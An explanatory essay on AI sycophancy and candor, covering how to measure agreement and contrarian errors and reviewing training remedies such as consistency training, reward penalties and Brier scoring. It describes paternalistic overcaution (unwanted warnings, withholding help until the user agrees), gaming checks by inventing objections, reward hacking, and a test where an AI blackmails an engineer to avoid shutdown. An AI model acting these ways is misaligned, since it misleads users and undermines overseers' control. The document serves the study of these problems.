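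An assistant can satisfy specific checks without being candid. If the test is whether a reply mentions the customs budget, the assistant could mention it in the last line of a glowing report. If graders count objections, it could invent some. A general duty is still useful for judging cases the checks don't cover.

### When candor becomes paternalism

A stronger duty of candor could also encourage an assistant to interfere with a decision that belongs to the manager. The assistant might add warnings nobody wanted, repeat an objection after she has made up her mind, or withhold help until she agrees.

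The rules for lawyers separate advice from control. Rule 2.1 lets lawyers raise moral, economic, social and political considerations, but the ethics office reads it as not requiring them to, so a lawyer shouldn't face discipline for leaving them out. The AI documents set similar limits. Claude's constitution warns against needless caveats and unrequested moralizing. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should raise a concern briefly and, once the user understands it, respect the user's choice.

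Hiding bad news can be paternalistic too. An assistant that inflates the chance of success to protect the manager's feelings has decided for her that she can't cope with the truth. She also can't make her own decision about Canada if the assistant has misrepresented the facts. Candor and respect for her choice therefore usually support each other, as long as the assistant states its view and then lets her decide.

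The reply is less convincing when someone doesn't want to know. A person with a serious illness may ask what a treatment involves without wanting to hear the odds of survival. Washington State Bar News notes that legal clients sometimes avoid bad news too. An assistant can respect that wish by answering the question and offering to say more, as long as it gives no false reassurance.

An assistant has more reason to speak up as the possible harm grows, especially if others would bear it. An assistant helping with the manager's pitch needn't reopen the decision to launch, but it should point out a delivery date that the company can't meet, because the retailers haven't chosen to take that risk.

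## Training an assistant to disagree when it should

An assistant that never gives in to a mistaken user may be an excellent adviser, or it may just disagree with everyone. Developers who train against sycophancy will keep the version that scores best, so they need a test that distinguishes good advice from constant disagreement.

### Counting errors in both directions

Suppose a tester collects 100 business plans that have since succeeded or failed. The person asking has said which outcome she expects for each, and she is right about 60 of them. Three assistants predict the outcomes. The first always agrees with her, the second always disagrees, and the third ignores her opinion and is right three times in four, whether she is right or wrong.

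| | Always agrees | Always disagrees | Ignores her opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when she is right (60 files) | 60 | 0 | 45 |
| Correct when she is wrong (40 files) | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Total correct | 60 | 40 | 75 |
| Sides with her when she is wrong | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Contradicts her when she is right | 0 | 60 | 15 |

A test that counts only how often an assistant sides with a wrong opinion finds no errors by the contrarian and ranks it first, although it is the worst adviser of the three. If the test also counts how often each assistant disagrees with a correct opinion, the error totals are 40, 60 and 25, which puts the assistants in the right order.

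Many tests of sycophancy count errors in only one direction. Yang and colleagues, for example, focused on "regressive" sycophancy, in which a model under pressure changes a correct answer to a wrong one, rather than "progressive" sycophancy, in which it changes a wrong answer to a correct one. That is reasonable for a study of the causes of sycophancy, but a developer who used the same score to choose between training methods could end up with a model that disagrees when it shouldn't.

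The table still doesn't show what caused each error. The third assistant agrees with a wrong opinion ten times even though it ignores the opinions. To check whether an opinion changed the answer, the tester should run each file with a favorable leaning, with an unfavorable one, and with none. Suppose an assistant gives a plan a 40% chance of success when the principal expresses no view. A sycophantic assistant might say 60% when she is keen and 25% when she is doubtful, while a contrarian might say 30% and 50%. Without the neutral run, the tester would see a gap between the two estimates but not whether her enthusiasm had raised one or her doubts had lowered the other.

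An assistant that ignores everything the user says would pass all three runs, so some files also need a version with real evidence, such as a signed distributor contract. Ma and colleagues built a similar test. After a model answers a question, the user either suggests a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?" or supplies a reference note that supports the right one. Before any extra training, three of the four small models gave up between 50% and 74% of their correct answers under pressure, and the fourth, Qwen3-8B, gave up 17%. With the note, the models corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers.

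When the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, the models corrected only 40% to 56%. A reference note deserves somewhat more trust than a user's unsourced claim, but the wording was otherwise the same. A model can therefore defer too easily to an unsupported claim and still give too little weight to a good argument from the same person.

### Teaching a model that opinions are irrelevant

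Jerry Wei and colleagues proposed an early remedy in 2023, summarized in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned models (trained finished models a little further) on synthetic examples in which the user's opinion was unrelated to the truth. In an invented example, one user is sure that 15% of $80,000 is $15,000, another is sure that it is $12,000, and the model learns to answer $12,000 to both.

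This method needs questions with known answers. It also teaches the model that users' opinions don't matter, which is true of the training examples but not of every user.

Ma and colleagues found that training models to resist pressure can also make them worse at accepting good evidence. They used direct preference optimization on pairs of answers in which the better one held firm under pressure, and trained four models on each of four sets of questions. The training made models give in less often in 12 of the 16 combinations, but in nine of those 12 it also made them worse at accepting good evidence on at least one of two measures. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 33 percentage points less often on fact-checking questions, but corrected its mistakes 49 to 54 points less often when it received evidence. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3-8B, which had resisted pressure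 best before the training and gave in more often afterward. Ma and colleagues found similar trade-offs when they trained models only to imitate the better answers, which is closer to Wei and colleagues' method.

Training an assistant both to hold firm and to accept evidence sometimes avoids the trade-off between them, but not always. When Ma and colleagues combined training pairs that rewarded each behavior, both behaviors improved in nine of the 16 combinations. On questions about obscure facts, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 47 points less often and accepted evidence 14 to 20 points more often.

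### Matching the answer the model gives without the leaning

Consistency training doesn't require known correct answers. Irpan and colleagues first ask a model a plain question and record its answer. They then add a remark such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" to the question and train the model to repeat the answer it gave before it saw the user's preference.

Irpan and colleagues also tried training the model so that its internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt, matches what it would have been without the remark. An experiment on the small model Gemma 2 2B suggested this could work. When they copied the activity from the plain prompt into the model as it processed the prompt with the remark, it avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%.

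Both versions reduced sycophancy in four Gemma models and in Gemini 2.5 Flash without making them less accurate on ordinary questions. Training on answers from an older model was worse in almost every comparison. But the users in these tests suggested only wrong answers.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. They trained two small models with four kinds of consistency training. All four made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions of the kind used in training, but also less likely to follow correct ones. In seven of the eight combinations of model and method, the drop for correct suggestions was 1.1 to 1.4 times as large as the drop for wrong ones. In the eighth it was 3.6 times as large, because the training barely reduced how often the model followed wrong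 suggestions.

This isn't entirely a fault, because the suggestions came without reasons and the models had only their own knowledge to judge them by. An assistant that rightly gives a remark no weight will ignore it even when it is correct. The loss matters when users are right more often than chance, as the principal is in the 100 files, or when they give reasons, as in Ma and colleagues' test. Gupta and colleagues tried to teach the models how much weight to give a suggestion by moving the target answers toward it, as Bayes' rule would if the user were right 80% of the time. That mostly weakened the whole remedy, so the models went back to following more of the wrong suggestions as well as more of the correct ones.

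The position of the suggestion also made a large difference. Gupta and colleagues had placed every training suggestion before the question. When the suggestion came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods reduced the tendency to follow wrong suggestions by less than a tenth, and a third method made one model worse. Someone who pastes in a business plan and writes "I'm keen to go ahead" underneath might get little benefit from such training. Varying the position during training helped with this problem, but not with the loss of correct suggestions.

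Consistency training can also backfire. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani found that methods that reliably reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) consistently increased sycophancy. They suggest that reward hacks tend to be narrow and varied, whereas agreeing with the user works almost everywhere, so consistency training can strengthen the tendency to agree. According to Gupta and colleagues, the models in that study were already sycophantic. A developer should therefore check that a model's answers are good before using them as targets. If the furniture company's plan for Canada is written enthusiastically, the model's answer may be too favorable even when it doesn't see the manager's remark.

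### Changing what the reward pays for

A developer can also change the reward that makes agreement attractive. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes subtracting a penalty from answers that endorse a user's claim, but only on prompts where the claim is false. With r again standing for the reward and A for agreement (1 or 0), the new reward on those prompts is:

Corrected reward = r − λA

The penalty λ is just large enough to stop RLHF from increasing agreement with the false claim:

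λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here β is the strength of training, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights, e^(βr), that training gives to agreeing and correcting answers.

In the earlier example of a false claim about customs rules, 40 of 100 possible answers agreed with the manager, and RLHF raised that share to 50%. After training, the 40 agreeing answers had a total weight of 100, or 2.5 each on average, and the 60 correcting answers also had a total weight of 100, or about 1.67 each. The ratio of these averages is 1.5, so with β = 1 the penalty is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The penalty reduces the total weight of the agreeing answers from 100 to about 67, which brings agreement back to 40%. Within each group, training still gives more weight to answers with higher rewards, so the model can keep learning to be clear and kind.

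The paper proves that this is the smallest change to the trained model that prevents RLHF from increasing sycophancy. It does not remove the sycophancy the model had before RLHF, which may be most of the total. It also requires the developer to know which claims are false. Penalizing agreement on every prompt would be simpler, but it would reward the assistant for contradicting the manager when she is right.

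Agreement is also hard to detect, especially when a model agrees by leaving something out, and a model trained against an unreliable detector can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The proposal is theoretical, but the paper cites Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by using a similar penalty to choose among a model's answers.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried to edit the reward model directly. They tested five public reward models on questions that each model got right when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested an answer, the models favored it 24% to 63% of the time if it was wrong and 60% to nearly 100% of the time if it was right.

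To remove a bias, Fein and colleagues compare a reward model's average internal activity on two sets of answers that differ only in the feature of interest, such as hedged and direct answers. The difference between the averages is a direction, p. They then subtract the part of each answer's internal activity, h, that lies along it:

New activity = h − (p · h)p

This reduced some simpler biases, including one against hedged answers, but did not work well for agreement. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also losing agreement with users who were right or accepting some other drawback. Good answers often agree with users, so the signal the researchers wanted to remove was mixed with one that the reward model needs.

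### Steering and instructions

Other remedies act while the model is answering, such as switching off the attention heads that carry the user's opinion. Chen and colleagues found that this hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions without an opinion. In their other two models, more heads carried the opinion. But they studied questions on which the user was wrong, and a model that can't register the user's opinion probably can't benefit when that opinion is correct.

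Ma and colleagues tried steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The direction for giving in to pressure partly overlapped with the direction for accepting evidence, so pushing a model away from giving in also pushed it away from accepting evidence. Removing the overlap before steering modestly improved results on one set of questions, though not in every model.

Instructing the model is the easiest remedy, but the instructions that Shapira and colleagues tried made models less likely to follow reliable sources as well as less likely to follow users. In the leading models, the correlation between these two effects was 0.87. In two open models, where they also tried steering, it was 0.90. They compared versions of the same model, so differences between models in how readily they change their answers can't explain the correlation.

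A high correlation means that fixes with a larger drop for users also tended to have a larger drop for reliable sources, but the two drops need not be the same size. Some of these fixes could therefore be worth using despite the drop for reliable sources.

An instruction that describes both errors may work better. Naveed and Fain's "objective" assistant had such an instruction and was right far more often than the ordinary version when users pushed back. The manager could similarly write, "Give me the estimate you would give if I opposed this plan, and change it only for evidence." A new conversation that leaves out her opinion is still more reliable.

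### Whether candor generalizes

Most of this training uses short factual questions, but people also ask for advice about business plans and quarrels. The training is much more useful if a model that learns to hold firm on facts also becomes more candid in general.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports encouraging results on a related problem: AI misbehavior in fictional dilemmas, such as one where the AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasoning about why the AI should behave that way, the rate fell to about 3%.

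In the next set of training examples, the user faced the dilemma and asked for advice. The user had a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer based on Claude's constitution. These examples worked about as well as the best training on dilemmas like those in the test, using one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests.

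In those conversations, the assistant practiced something close to giving candid advice to a person who already leaned toward an answer. But the main tests measured the AI's own conduct, so they don't show that it became less flattering about business plans. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on cases like the test could improve the test score without improving results on broader audits, which makes the remaining problem harder to find. A model trained to withstand "Are you sure?" might likewise learn to resist that question and little else. Examples that explain why a user's hopes are not evidence may work better across different situations, but that still needs testing.

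Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Two other results fit this view. Gupta and colleagues' training worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of hint, and Shapira and colleagues found that removing the weights behind factual sycophancy had no consistent effect on excessive praise.

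A model may therefore be candid about some subjects and not others. Until there is better evidence, developers should test candor separately on facts, on feedback about people's work and on personal conflicts. A model's written reasoning may not show whether the user's opinion influenced its answer because, as Lindsey reports, the newest Claude models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. Developers can avoid that problem by comparing the answers a model gives when users signal different opinions.

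### Paying for accuracy and calibration

When the right answer later becomes known, a reward can discourage both sycophancy and contrarianism. One standard method is the Brier score, which penalizes a forecast by the square of its error. If an assistant gives a plan a 60% chance of working, the penalty is 0.6², or 0.36, if the plan fails and 0.4², or 0.16, if it works.

Suppose the assistant's best estimate for the Canadian launch is 40%. The table shows the average penalty it should expect from three possible answers.

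| Stated chance | Penalty if the plan works | Penalty if it fails | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, to look tough | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 40%, the honest estimate | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 60%, to please the manager | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

The honest answer has the lowest expected penalty, which grows with the square of the distance from that answer in either direction. Over many forecasts, this pushes a model toward calibration, so that about 40% of the plans it rates at 40% succeed. The reward should not include a bonus for surprising answers that turn out to be right, because that would restore the incentive to contradict described in models of anti-herding.

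The Brier score also improves with warranted updating. In the 100 files, the assistant that ignores the principal is right 75% of the time, and if it always states that confidence, its average penalty is 0.188. It is right in 45 of the 55 files where she happens to agree with it (82%) and in 30 of the other 45 (67%). If it states those figures instead, its average penalty falls to 0.182. Its verdicts haven't changed, so a test that counts only right and wrong verdicts would not show the improvement.

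The mix of training examples matters as much as the scoring. Gupta and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained models with user suggestions that were correct half the time and rewarded only correct answers. The models still performed well when the suggestion was right. If 80% of the suggestions had been wrong, a model could have scored 80% on questions with two possible answers by contradicting every user. Contradicting the principal in all 100 files would score 40%.

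An even split also has a drawback, because on questions with two possible answers it teaches a model that a user's opinion is no evidence of which one is right, when the principal's opinion is weak evidence. Developers could instead describe some users as more reliable than others, make sure the descriptions are accurate, and let the model learn from the reward how much weight to give each user's opinion.

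Ordinary reward models work against this training because they tend to favor confident answers. All five that Fein and colleagues tested preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer after "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was hedged in this way, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Removing the internal directions associated with stated confidence doubled one reward model's ability to match confidence to correctness, but removing them completely made two others worse. Until developers fix this bias, training on preferences may teach assistants to overstate their confidence.

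### When nobody has the answer

A developer can't grade a model's advice about the Canadian launch against a known result. The result will take years, may depend on luck, and will never exist if the manager cancels the plan. The developer can train the model on old plans whose results are known, provided the model hasn't already read about them, but what it learns may not carry over to new plans.

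Developers could also reward an assistant for giving the same estimate to users who favor a plan and users who doubt it. This doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but an assistant that gave every plan a 50% chance of success would earn the full reward. The method would also penalize an assistant for changing its estimate when a user's remark contained real evidence. It is safer to use this reward alongside questions with known answers than in place of them.

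Developers can also have graders judge the assistant's reasoning, including whether it found a flaw that the developers planted in the user's plan. The graders should see any evidence the user gave but not which answer the user wanted, so that they can't reward the assistant for agreeing with the user unless its reply reveals the user's preference.

Poor graders are still a problem. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they chose training examples using scores from their RLHF preference model than when they used another language model as a judge. They think the preference model was bad at recognizing good behavior in those dilemmas. Having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution helped much more. The model trained on advice misbehaved 19% of the time without the rewrites and about 1% of the time with them.

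Written principles can therefore partly replace an answer key. They can help a grader see that a reply hides uncertainty or leaves out an objection, but they can't establish whether the right estimate for Canada is 40% or 55%.

### One instance to assess and another to reply

A developer can hide the user's leaning from the model instead of training the model to disregard it. Two copies of the model would work in separate conversations. The first would read the plan and the question, but not the manager's remark endorsing the plan, and would record an estimate, its reasons and the plan's main flaws. The second would read that assessment and the manager's full message, then write the reply. It would have to report the first estimate unchanged and explain any revision, so the manager might see an estimate of 40% based on the plan alone and 52% after taking her endorsement into account.

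This is the procedure suggested for appraisers, who would record a value before reading the contract. It should be easier with AI, because a new instance has no memory of the manager unless the developer provides that memory.

Her message is harder to divide. If she writes, "Three retailers have told me they'll stock our benches, so I'm sure this will work," the first half is evidence and the second half is a leaning. Removing the whole sentence would lose the evidence about the retailers, but keeping it would reveal her view. The second instance could instead pass on her factual claims in neutral words and show her the result so she could correct any mistakes. The plan may still reveal what she hopes for, especially if she wrote it.

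The second instance could also undermine the assessment. It might report the 40% correctly but surround it with so much encouragement that she takes it for a "yes", or it might leave the missing customs budget out of the list of flaws. She could catch this more easily if she were able to read the first instance's assessment herself. However, she should not treat the two instances as independent advisers, because they are copies of the same model. If that model overestimates the chances of retail launches, both instances will.

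None of the experiments described here tested this arrangement with real users. Consistency training is a related method. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), Han and colleagues pair a "teacher" that sees only the question with a "student" that also sees the user's wrong suggestion. A model trained this way gives one answer, so the user can't tell how much a leaning still influences it. Two instances leave a record of the estimate before and after the manager's opinion is included. A tester could run the 100 files through them and check whether the second instance raises its estimate as much for enthusiasm as for a signed contract.
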